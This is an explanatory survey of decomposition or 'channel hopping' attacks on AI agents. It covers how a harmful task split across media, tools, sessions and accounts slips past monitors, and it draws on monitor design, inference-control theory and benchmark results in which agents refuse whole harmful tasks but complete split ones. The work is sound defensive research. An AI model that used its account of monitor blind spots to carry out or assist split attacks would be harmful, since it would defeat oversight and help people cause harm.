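# Channel hopping: harmful tasks split across media, tools and conversations, and how monitors can join the pieces

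## Agents, channels and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading messages, calling tools such as a web browser or a database, and acting on the results. Companies that offer agents usually add monitors, which are separate systems that read some of an agent's traffic and flag what looks harmful. Channel hopping means splitting a harmful task into parts that travel by different paths, for instance as a picture and a sentence, or in two conversations a day apart. Each part looks harmless on its own, and no single monitor reads them all.

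*Channel hopping* is a descriptive name that radio engineers used first. In *PACMAN Attack* (2023), a paper on private 5G networks in factories, an attacker hops from one radio channel to the next until it finds the one its victim is using. Papers on AI mostly use the term *decomposition attack*. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this as a harmful goal split into requests that accomplish it together, though none does so alone. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) notes that these fragments need not share a conversation or any history.

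### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as language models that use tools in a loop and adjust to the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read. The model produces either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

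The user's message is only a small part of the prompt. In Codex, the prompt also includes the developer's instructions, a description of every available tool, the user's standing instructions and a note on the working folder. Codex adds each tool result to the prompt during the run. If the agent opens an email or a web page, a stranger's text enters the same prompt as the user's request.

Content also leaves an agent by several routes. Bolin stresses that an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls can make to files on the user's machine, as well as its closing message. That message may be one line reporting that a file now exists, so a filter that checks only the message misses most of what the agent did.

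The agent's memory is also short. Within a conversation, Codex sends the full history to the model each time. When the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A new session starts with a cleared context. Codex also makes each request self-contained, partly to serve customers who have opted out of data retention. For those customers, the provider has little stored text to search for patterns afterwards.

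### Where a task can be split

A channel is any separate path by which content reaches or leaves an agent. Five kinds matter, ordered roughly by how hard it is for a defender to piece together content split across them, starting with the easiest.

*Media.* Agents take in more than text. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, worked from screenshots, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Part of a harmful request can therefore be in an image or recording while the accompanying text is harmless on its own. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that safety filters, which developers often train on text, have difficulty detecting malicious intent in other media.

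*Tools and services.* Kothamasu and colleagues built 253 harmful tasks for an office agent with access to databases, chat, cloud storage and code repositories. Each task uses up to seven services, with an average of 2.61. Tools within one agent can have different protections. In Codex, the built-in restrictions on file and network access cover only the agent's own command-line tool, and external tools that the user connects must enforce their own restrictions.

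One scenario in the benchmark *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) spreads an attack on a server-management agent across 24 sessions. Of the 25 messages, four carry fragments of the attack. The others are ordinary work, so a reviewer who samples a few sessions will probably find nothing.

*Accounts.* A user can open several accounts, each with its own clean history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "distributed" for attacks that use several accounts.

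The fragments can also go to models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a combination of models can produce harmful results at much higher rates than any one of them alone, even when the adversary breaks no model's safeguards. No company then has all the fragments, however good its monitor is.

### A payroll example

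In an invented example, a payroll clerk uses an office agent. On Monday, the clerk has it read the salary records and save a copy to a shared folder. On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent condenses the file into a one-page summary. On Wednesday, in a third session, it mails the summary to an address outside the firm without approval. Four common safeguards would have the following information.

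| Safeguard | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts | A clerk asks for payroll records | A request to summarise a file | A request to send a document |
| Filter on outputs | "The file is saved" | "The summary is ready" | "The email is sent" |
| Log of the mail tool | Nothing | Nothing | One attachment, one outside address |
| Session monitor | A clerk's usual work with payroll data | A long file becomes a short one | A document leaves the firm |

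Every cell describes routine office work. The gaps between the safeguards result from where each one is placed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the company's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer, and tool checks run only for the tool they are attached to. It advises developers to place validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In the payroll case that is the mail tool, which is a sensible place for a check, but the mail tool has no record of where the attachment came from.

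The session monitor has its best chance on Wednesday. If the agent opens the summary before sending it, the salaries appear in the trace (the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results), and the monitor can read them next to the outside address. That is still weak evidence, because firms send salary figures to outside accountants every month, and a harmless version of this case would look identical except for who owns the address. A reviewer who reads all three sessions together can see that the page came from the payroll database two days earlier and knows what to check, but still can't tell whether the recipient was entitled to the data. The system needs some record of who may receive what to settle that, such as a provenance label that stays with the file.

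The invented clerk is a mild case. Companies have reported real cases, including intrusions into computer networks, in which each request on its own looked about as ordinary as the clerk's.

### What a monitor sees, when it judges and what it scores

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function.

The *view* is the part of the trace that the monitor reads. At one extreme, a stateless monitor judges each message with no memory of earlier ones. A cumulative monitor reads everything in the conversation up to the current message. It would connect the three payroll steps if the clerk had taken them in one conversation, but it can't read the previous day's conversation. Saying that a monitor "has context" is therefore vague unless the description also states where that context ends.

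A *stateful* monitor keeps a record of earlier items and uses it in later judgments, and here too the boundary differs between designs. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stateful defence that keeps a buffer of one user's past queries and responses under a stable account. It would join Monday to Wednesday as long as the clerk stayed logged in under one name. Kothamasu and colleagues object that attackers may open new accounts or turn to other models. The online monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a year later partly answers this objection, since for each new request it also retrieves related material from other users' accounts, but it cannot retrieve requests sent to another company.

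A monitor with a wider view has to read more. A stateless monitor reads each message once, while a cumulative monitor that judges after every message rereads the whole conversation each time, so the amount of reading grows with the square of the conversation's length. For a conversation of 72 messages, the cumulative monitor does 2,628 message readings instead of 72.

The *cadence* is how often the monitor judges, such as after every message or only after the agent's own messages. A monitor can raise a flag only when it runs. If the payroll firm checks its traces overnight, it may well find the problem, but only after the email has gone and nobody can call it back. Pramod and colleagues define a formal measure of whether a flag comes in time.

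The *score* measures how suspicious an item is, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and the monitor flags any item that reaches a chosen threshold. The monitor's designers decide what the score rates. One monitor may rate whether the user's requests in a conversation add up to something harmful, while another may rate whether the agent should be taking its latest action. The two scores might well be similar in the payroll case, but they differ when the user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from somewhere else.

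### Recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 8 of the harmful sessions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 99 out of 990, or 10%.

Even with these seemingly respectable figures, reviewers will open 107 flagged sessions to find 8 harmful ones. Because harmful sessions are rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Overall accuracy would hide this problem. Google's guide for developers notes that when only 1% of cases are positive, a system that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless.

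For this reason researchers usually fix the false-positive rate and then compare recall. Pramod and colleagues cap the rate at 10%, which works for ranking monitors. But on a service with a million harmless sessions a day, that would mean up to 100,000 false alarms, so recall at this setting is little evidence of whether a large provider could use the monitor.

The third measure, *AUC* (area under the curve), needs no threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful sessions score 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless ones score 7, 3, 2 and 1. The harmful session scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

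Someone still has to pick a threshold. With these scores, a threshold of 8 gives no false alarms but catches only one of the three harmful sessions. A threshold of 4 catches all three but flags one harmless session in four. AUC also doesn't show whether a tolerable threshold exists. If a quarter of harmless sessions receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that quarter.

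A monitor's recall on split tasks also depends on whether one counts sessions or tasks. Suppose a monitor flags Wednesday's payroll session and passes the other two. Its recall is one in three by session but 100% by task, since all three sessions belong to one task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count by task, treating an attack as caught once the monitor blocks any harmful request in it. This is reasonable, since one correct flag can start an investigation. But an innocent user's chance of being flagged also grows with each session the monitor judges. With a false-positive rate of 5% per session and independent errors, a user with 20 harmless sessions has a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

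### Who is behind the harm

The salary figures could leave the firm in three ways. The clerk may want to leak them. An email in the clerk's inbox may contain an instruction that the agent follows as though the clerk had given it, which is known as *prompt injection*. Or the agent may send them out with no attacker involved. OpenAI used the same division for Operator, where the user, the website or the model might be "misaligned". The third case can happen without any bad intent. On 100 typical tasks, before OpenAI added safeguards, the model made 13 errors, one of which was sending an email to the wrong recipient.

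How a defender should respond depends on this distinction. Suspending the clerk's account is fair if the leak was deliberate, but not if the clerk was the victim of an injection. The distinction also affects what a monitor can detect. In an injection case, everything the user wrote is innocent, so a monitor that rates only the user's requests will find nothing wrong, while one that rates the agent's actions can still examine the outgoing email.

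Anthropic's reports on its models similarly separate the sources. The June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers attacks on agents under "agentic safety" and the models' own behaviour under a separate "alignment assessment". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic evaluated both malicious use and resistance to prompt injection.

Channel hopping concerns malicious users and planted instructions. Harm that begins with the agent itself is mainly studied in a neighbouring field, AI control, which treats the model as a possible adversary. Malicious users and planted instructions can also use similar methods. Pramod and colleagues note that an outside agent, as well as the user, can direct a decomposition attack, in which case the fragments come from a party whose orders the user never meant to follow.

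## Theory: why parts that are safe alone can be harmful together

The payroll clerk's three sessions are a new form of a problem that database researchers worked on in the 1970s. A statistical database, such as a census, should release totals and averages for groups but reveal nothing about any one person. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives a simple example of why this is difficult. Suppose an engineering department has only one female professor. If the database releases the total salary of all professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract to find her salary. Both totals are ordinary statistics, but together they disclose a protected fact. Database researchers call this the inference problem.

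A database that refuses questions about very small groups can still reveal one person's data, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979). In their example, a database covers 12 university staff, and Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The database refuses any query that matches fewer than 2 or more than 10 people, so nobody can ask for Dodd's salary directly. But it will give the total salary for all the women ($90,000) and for all the women who are not computer science professors ($75,000), and the difference is Dodd's $15,000. *The Tracker* concludes that almost all databases allow such combinations, and that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure the records.

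The decision on one query therefore has to depend on the queries before it. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, describe a user who starts with some known facts and learns more with each answer. Security fails once the known facts include a forbidden one. In their example of nine political donors, a user who already knows that one donor gave $60,000 needs only two permitted totals to work out what another gave. The sugar industry total of $120,000, minus the Northeast total of $90,000, plus the known $60,000, is $90,000.

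They also proved that restricting queries can protect individual records. Suppose each query must cover exactly *k* records, no two queries may share more than *r* of them, and the user knows *l* records in advance. The user then needs at least 1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r* queries to expose a new record. With groups of 20, an overlap of at most 2 and no prior knowledge, that is 11 queries, so a database that stops at 10 is safe from exact disclosure by this route.

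Denning and Schlorer dismissed overlap limits as impractical because most studies need overlapping groups, such as everyone and then only the women. Some of the controls they survey add noise to the answers, and others withhold answers. Among those that withhold answers, "memoryless" controls keep no record of earlier queries, like stateless monitors, while "audit-based" controls do keep one, like stateful monitors. "A priori" controls fix in advance which statistics the database may release. The most thorough audit-based control they describe records everything that users could deduce from the answers so far and detects when a new answer would reveal one person's value exactly. This is possible because sums obey simple algebra, but nobody has a comparable algebra for what a reader could deduce from a language model's answers.

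The related *aggregation problem* concerns collections that are more sensitive than any item in them. *NCSC Technical Report*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of an intelligence agency's phone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Similarly, a report of one failed network circuit reveals little to an adversary, but the full list may show that the network temporarily depends on a single link. Keeping every failure report secret would be impractical, and it is hard to set a rule for how many can safely be disclosed. Some researchers considered such rules fundamentally unsound. *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, by Motro, Marks and Jajodia, proposes that designers name the specific secrets they want to protect from piecemeal disclosure. That is good advice for AI monitoring too, although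 the list would be much longer for a general-purpose agent.

### Judging each output by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter can judge from a text's meaning if a language model should be allowed to read or write it. For computer code, it can't in general, because Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but note that detecting malware on real machines has also proved hard.

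Their next result holds for texts of limited length. Suppose the user and the model can share a reversible way of rewriting text that the filter has no access to. Any innocent-looking output could then be a rewritten harmful one, so a filter that must never let harmful meaning through has to block every output. This worst-case result assumes a model that can carry out any such rewriting and a filter that is allowed no mistakes. The theorem does not rule out a filter that catches 95% of harmful outputs, which may be well worth having.

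The part of the paper closest to channel hopping is about *mosaic prompts*, its term for tasks split across separate conversations. The filter can guarantee only that each component is permissible, because it has no access to the other components or the plan for joining them. Checking for banned words instead of judging meaning doesn't help, because the components need not contain banned words.

The danger depends on who supplies the plan. A model that outputs single letters has technically supplied every component of a piece of malware, but it hasn't helped anyone write it. The user must already know how the parts fit together, and the paper acknowledges that this requirement rules out some attacks. The requirement is somewhat less of a barrier with agents, because a tool that receives several of the model's outputs may combine them itself.

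### When the parts carry no information at all

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to a case in which one agent has ability A, another has ability B, and anyone with both can reach a forbidden result F. Each agent passes a safety check alone but the pair fails, so checking every component of a system does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves the same thing in a few lines of formal logic. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. Spera's newer contribution is the finding that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs, taken from two public collections of tool-using tasks, contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure indicates how common the structure is, not how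 often people misuse it.

An example with two bits shows this exactly. Let *s* be a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let *r* be a second bit set by a separate coin toss. The operation XOR gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The four combinations of *s* and *r* are equally likely.

| *s* (secret) | *r* (first part) | *s* XOR *r* (second part) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
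| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only *r* learns nothing about *s*, because the coin toss did not depend on *s*. Someone who sees only the second part also learns nothing, because if it is 1, then *s* is 0 in one of the two remaining cases and 1 in the other. Each part alone therefore carries zero bits of information about the secret, but the two together carry one full bit, because anyone who has both can work out *s* with certainty.

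A more intelligent monitor would do no better here if it still read only one part. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which studies leaks between customers who share an AI system, gives a general limit on the *balanced accuracy* of a monitor that reads a single trace. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items blocked and the share of harmless items approved, and for such a monitor it is at most ½ + ½TV. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how differently harmful and harmless traces are distributed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the XOR case, TV is 0 for either part alone, so a monitor that reads one part can't achieve a balanced accuracy above ½. If the monitor reads both parts and is looking for a particular value of *s*, TV is 1 and perfect accuracy is possible.

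### Measuring what safe answers give away

Real answers usually fall between these extremes, and each helps a little. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure that help. Most safety tests assume an attacker who wants a forbidden text, and check whether the model produced it. The paper instead considers an *inferential adversary*, who wants to know something and doesn't care whether any single answer looks forbidden.

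The measure is *impermissible information leakage*. Let *p* be the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and *p′* the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*).

The logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final confidence distinguishes the two cases. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98 for the adversary who ends up nearly certain and 0.02 for the one who still has almost no idea.

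The researchers tested this with small models that put harmless-looking questions to a larger model behind input and output filters. The targets were multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. They compared decomposition with an automated jailbreak, which tries to make the model answer the forbidden question itself. In biology, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for the jailbreak with one small model, and 0.59 and 0.28 with another. The filters also raised fewer flags against decomposition. With the first model, they raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak attack. These attacks typically involved six exchanges. In chemistry, the advantage was not statistically significant with the first model. Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for real harm, because picking the right option is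 much easier than carrying out a project.

A defense mechanism meets the paper's criterion if the expected leakage over any *k* exchanges stays below a limit ε, for any questions the adversary chooses and any prior beliefs within a specified range. Checking every combination of *k* questions is infeasible, so the researchers proved that if each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. The XOR example shows why the extra term is necessary. Each part alone leaks nothing, so *k*ε is zero, and the whole bit comes from the dependence.

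The paper also describes a mechanism that satisfies the limit for single answers. It returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty answer otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the most any single answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer leaks 0.5, and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.5 over ten questions with no dependence. Each answer may then leak 0.05, so *t* is 0.1, and users get a real answer one time in ten. If the provider plans for a hundred questions, users get a real answer one time in a hundred. Wherever the mechanism applies, usefulness falls by the same factor for honest users.

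A cleverer mechanism would still limit what honest users can learn. The paper proves that an honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance from an answer. The allowance can be large if the question has little to do with the forbidden one, or if the answer would steer an attacker towards a harmless conclusion. A virology student could therefore lose almost all the information in an answer, while someone asking about medieval poetry might lose none.

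This drawback depends on an assumption that favours the attacker. Glukhov, Han and colleagues assume that the adversary can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the mechanism must treat every question as if it were combined with whichever others would make it most harmful. A provider that could link the questions could restrict honest users less by keeping a running total of estimated leakage, as audit-based databases did, and withholding answers only when the total became worrying. The estimates would be rough, since nobody can calculate the worst-case leakage of a real model's answers, but most honest users would never reach the limit.

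### Adding up weak signals

A running total works if each fragment is at least slightly suspicious. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless items follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for fragments follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. The two curves overlap heavily, so a random fragment scores above a random harmless item only about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64).

If the monitor adds up the scores of 16 fragments and compares the sum with that of 16 harmless items, the shifts add up to 8. The random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of items, to 4. The gap is now two standard deviations and the AUC is 0.92. Mixing the same 16 fragments with 240 harmless items causes *dilution*. When the monitor adds up all 256 scores, the shift is still 8 but the standard deviation is 16, so the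 gap falls back to half a standard deviation and the AUC to 0.64.

| What the monitor adds up | Shift | Standard deviation | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fragment | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 16 fragments | 8 | 4 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 16 fragments and 48 harmless items | 8 | 8 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 16 fragments and 240 harmless items | 8 | 16 | 0.64 | 3% |

In general, for *k* fragments among *N* items, the gap in standard deviations is 0.5 × *k*/√*N*. If the surrounding traffic grows fourfold, an attack needs twice as many fragments to stand out as much. The last column shows that a high AUC can be misleading, since even the undiluted sum misses most attacks at a false-positive rate that a large provider might still find too high.

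Dilution occurs here because the monitor adds up every item. If it first picks out the items that belong together, its results move from the last row of the table towards the second. The cross-account monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues groups related requests for this reason, though its advantage also shrinks when the number of harmless requests becomes very large.

The calculation assumes that errors on different items are independent, which favors the monitor. A security researcher's harmless requests may all look slightly suspicious, and adding up their scores then makes the mistake worse. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores, the AUC for 16 fragments drops from 0.92 to 0.81. If the fragments are like the two halves of the XOR example, their scores don't shift at all, and adding up any number of them does no better than chance. To catch that kind of attack, a monitor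 has to read the content of the fragments together.

### Are incoming requests the best place to look?

If a monitor can't read everything, its designers have to choose what it should read. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* uses a theorem called the data processing inequality to argue for reading incoming requests. In the paper's account, the attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes what the agent and its tools do, and these actions produce the log. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it, no stage can contain more information about the goal than an earlier one. The log therefore contains at most as much information about the goal as the request, and usually less.

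The theorem is sound, but real cases often don't follow the chain. Suppose the payroll clerk lies when asking the agent to send the summary to "our accountants". If the chain held, the false request would leave even less evidence of the clerk's goal in the log. But such evidence may reach the log by another path. For example, the clerk might have registered the accountants' supposed web domain two days earlier, and a lookup by the mail tool would return that date, which wasn't in the request.

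Prompt injection breaks the chain more completely, since the user's innocent request carries no information about the stranger's goal, which enters mid-run with a tool result. Counting tool results as incoming requests would repair the argument, but the advice would then be to read everything that enters the agent's prompt, which is a much larger job. A mixed case is also possible. If the user's request carries *r* and a planted page carries *s* XOR *r*, the request reveals nothing about *s*, while a log containing both reveals all of it. The paper itself notes that files, database rows and scheduled jobs carry material from one session to the next, which is hard to fit into a single chain running in one direction.

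Even where the chain holds, the inequality only compares a monitor that reads the requests with one that reads the logs. It is not a reason to ignore the logs when a monitor can read both.

Data can also contain information that a monitor cannot use. The inequality concerns Shannon information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a more realistic quantity, usable information, as how much better a given class of predictors can predict something with the data than without it. Processing can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same Shannon information, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use only the decrypted text.

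Running an agent is a kind of processing. A request to execute a long script contains, in principle, everything the script will do, but a log entry recording that the script sent the payroll file to an outside address is far easier to judge. Rice's theorem supports this, since in general there is no shortcut for finding out what a program does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) adds that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters separate from the model can face insurmountable computational barriers, whether they read prompts or outputs. Monitors can have trouble using the information they have even without cryptography. In the experiments that accompany the data processing argument, a monitor that read every message did worse than one that read a short selection.

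*The Oversight Gap* accounts for this in its bound. If a monitor can apply only certain rules, for instance because it has only a rough description of a customer's private data, the bound counts only the distance between harmful and harmless traces that those rules can detect. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), which studies harmful code split between cooperating agents, likewise distinguishes monitors given the assembled object from those also given its decoded form.

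The better argument for reading requests is that they arrive before any damage is done. That is a good reason to check them early, but it doesn't make them the most informative thing to read.

### What a wider view can recover

The strict limits on split tasks all apply to monitors that see only parts, and none implies that a monitor with a wider view must fail. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues state that their strict result on outputs does not cover "global" methods that combine several sources, though they expect such methods to remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. Spera's results are more positive. Given a list of everything a group of agents can do and the rules for combining those abilities, a simple procedure finds everything the group could reach, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. The difficulty is writing the list, which may be feasible for an airline booking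 system with a dozen functions but is hardly feasible for an agent with a web browser and a command line.

Even a provider that sees every request can fail to detect a split task if it cannot tell which accounts cooperate. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this problem by comparing two cases with the same visible requests. In one, the requests come from a group that pools its answers, and in the other they come from several unrelated users. A monitor that reads only the requests must treat both cases alike, so it will either miss the group or flag the unrelated users. Reading more of the same traffic can't resolve this. According to the paper, earlier successes with stateful monitoring came from settings where the monitor could see the history across which the answers were shared. Evidence that two accounts belong together, such as a common payment card,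 may therefore be more useful to a provider than a better reading of what either account wrote.

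## Experiments on agents given a harmful task in pieces

The most direct test of split tasks on agents is DecompBench, a benchmark that Kothamasu and colleagues published in June 2026. It measures whether an agent that refuses a harmful office task will carry out the same task when it is split into separate steps. Its 253 tasks, all set in a simulated company, range from stealing documents to altering audit logs and invoices.

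### How DecompBench works

The researchers first listed 335 neutral actions that the company's software allows, such as reading a table or posting a message. They wrote 101 seed tasks by hand, each with a harmful goal, a target and a diagram showing which steps need the results of earlier ones. A program filled in the diagrams with actions from the list, one language model rejected implausible combinations, and another wrote out each goal as an instruction. The researchers checked every finished task themselves. Starting from a diagram ensures that each task has several dependent steps, which isn't always true of tasks borrowed from older benchmarks.

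Each agent received every task both whole, as a single message stating the harmful goal, and split by OpenAI's GPT-4o into a series of fragments, six on average. In the split form, the test software cleared the conversation history after each fragment, so the agent couldn't look back at earlier requests. Only changes to the simulated company persisted, so a file the agent saved in the second step was still there in the fifth. The payroll clerk's three sessions worked the same way.

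A run counts as a full completion only if it passes all of the task's checkpoints, such as whether a certain row now exists in the database. Fixed rules alone decide about three quarters of the checkpoints. GPT-4o helps judge the others, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any fragment, so the agent has about six chances to refuse instead of one.

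| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

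Six of the seven agents refused nearly all of the whole tasks and few of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small programming model that refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks. Every agent refused fewer split tasks than whole ones in all eight categories of harm. Small differences between agents are less reliable, because the researchers ran four of the seven only once.

### Refusals and skill

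Splitting a task also makes it easier. GPT-5-mini accepted about 12% of the whole tasks, or roughly 30 per run, and completed none of them. It completed 72% of the split tasks it didn't refuse. The whole tasks it accepted may have been unusual, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Qwen3-Coder completed 21% of the whole tasks it accepted and 33% of the split ones. Part of the rise in completions would therefore be expected from breaking any long job into steps. The fall in refusals is the better measure of how splitting affects safeguards.

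When agents failed at split tasks, they usually lacked the skill to complete them. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent, and in the rest the agent tried and made a mistake. In one case, GPT-5-mini kept sending a database badly formed commands, including one with a mistyped column name, until it ran out of steps. A failed task could still have done damage, since GPT-5-mini's first mistake came in the last third of the sequence in 57% of its skill failures. It passed 87% of all checkpoints but fully completed only 68% of tasks. Such mistakes are poor protection because developers are working hard to get rid of them.

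GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller models from the same companies. The stronger models' extra refusals account for about 11 points of the 20-point gap between the two OpenAI models, but only 8 of the 25 points between the two from Anthropic. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the runs and attributed the stronger models' failures to overthinking. These results are not enough to conclude that more capable agents are safer.

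These completion rates are for agents with no separate monitor watching them, so they don't predict how often such attacks would succeed against a company that has one. A real company might also require a manager's approval for some of the steps. The automated splitter was given the names of the company's files and tables, which many outsiders wouldn't have. But it planned every fragment in advance and couldn't change course after a refusal the way a patient human attacker would. The figures could be too high or too low for real attacks.

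### What a single fragment gives away

Kothamasu and colleagues also showed all 1,522 fragments, one at a time, to three guard models, which are small models trained to label text as harmless or harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. A human annotator who labelled 150 of the fragments agreed with the guards on 95% to 99% of them, depending on the guard. So the guards labelled most fragments harmless because those fragments contained nothing objectionable.

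If its flags fell at random, a guard that flags the remaining 3% of fragments would flag at least one in about 17% of six-part tasks. Those flags are evidence of an attack only if the guard flags ordinary office requests less often.

### Misuse uplift

A completed attack matters less if the attacker could have managed without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore define *misuse uplift* as

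Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak).

Here *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, safety-trained model, and *r*(weak) is the share that a weak model without restrictions completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 90% of the tasks and the attacker completes 95% with the strong one, the uplift is only 5 percentage points. Measuring uplift therefore requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model.

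DecompBench includes such a control. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with its tendency to refuse removed. It refused none of the tasks, but it also completed none and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints. Because it completed none, the uplift measured against it equals the completion rate, which is 68 points for GPT-5-mini and 43 for Claude Opus 5.

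That measure overstates the uplift, because attackers can get much better models than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-Coder and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, so anyone with the right hardware can download them and run them without a provider monitoring their use. Even with their safety training, they completed 32% and 53% of the split tasks. Measured against them, GPT-5-mini's uplift falls to 36 and 15 points, and Claude Opus 5 offers no uplift over GLM-5.3. For office tasks like these, even a perfect defence around the closed models would do little to stop an attacker with the hardware to run open-weight ones.

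The uplift may be larger for harder tasks. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, found that by consulting safety-trained models about separate parts of a harmful task, a weaker model could complete some tasks that it could not complete alone.

### When the pieces share one conversation

In the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, unlike in DecompBench, the agent can read the earlier fragments. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built it from 365 harmful tasks, nearly all from existing benchmarks, and had a language model spread each task over an average of 3.19 turns in a single conversation. The agents worked with files, a browser, a database, a note-taking service and a command line.

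Across six models, spreading out the task raised the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose success rate reached about 72%. Only 30% of the sequences are strict decompositions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69% of those, close to its overall rate. *Helpful to a Fault* also found that agents led through an illicit plan step by step completed substantially more of it than agents given the plan in a single prompt.

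The increases are much smaller than in DecompBench, and the shared conversation is only one possible reason. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on MT-AgentRisk, and the agents refused fewer whole tasks than in DecompBench but more split ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, refused 46% of the whole tasks and 24% of the split ones, compared with 88% and 6% in DecompBench. Apparently, the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk are less blatantly harmful, and the fragments reveal more of the harmful purpose.

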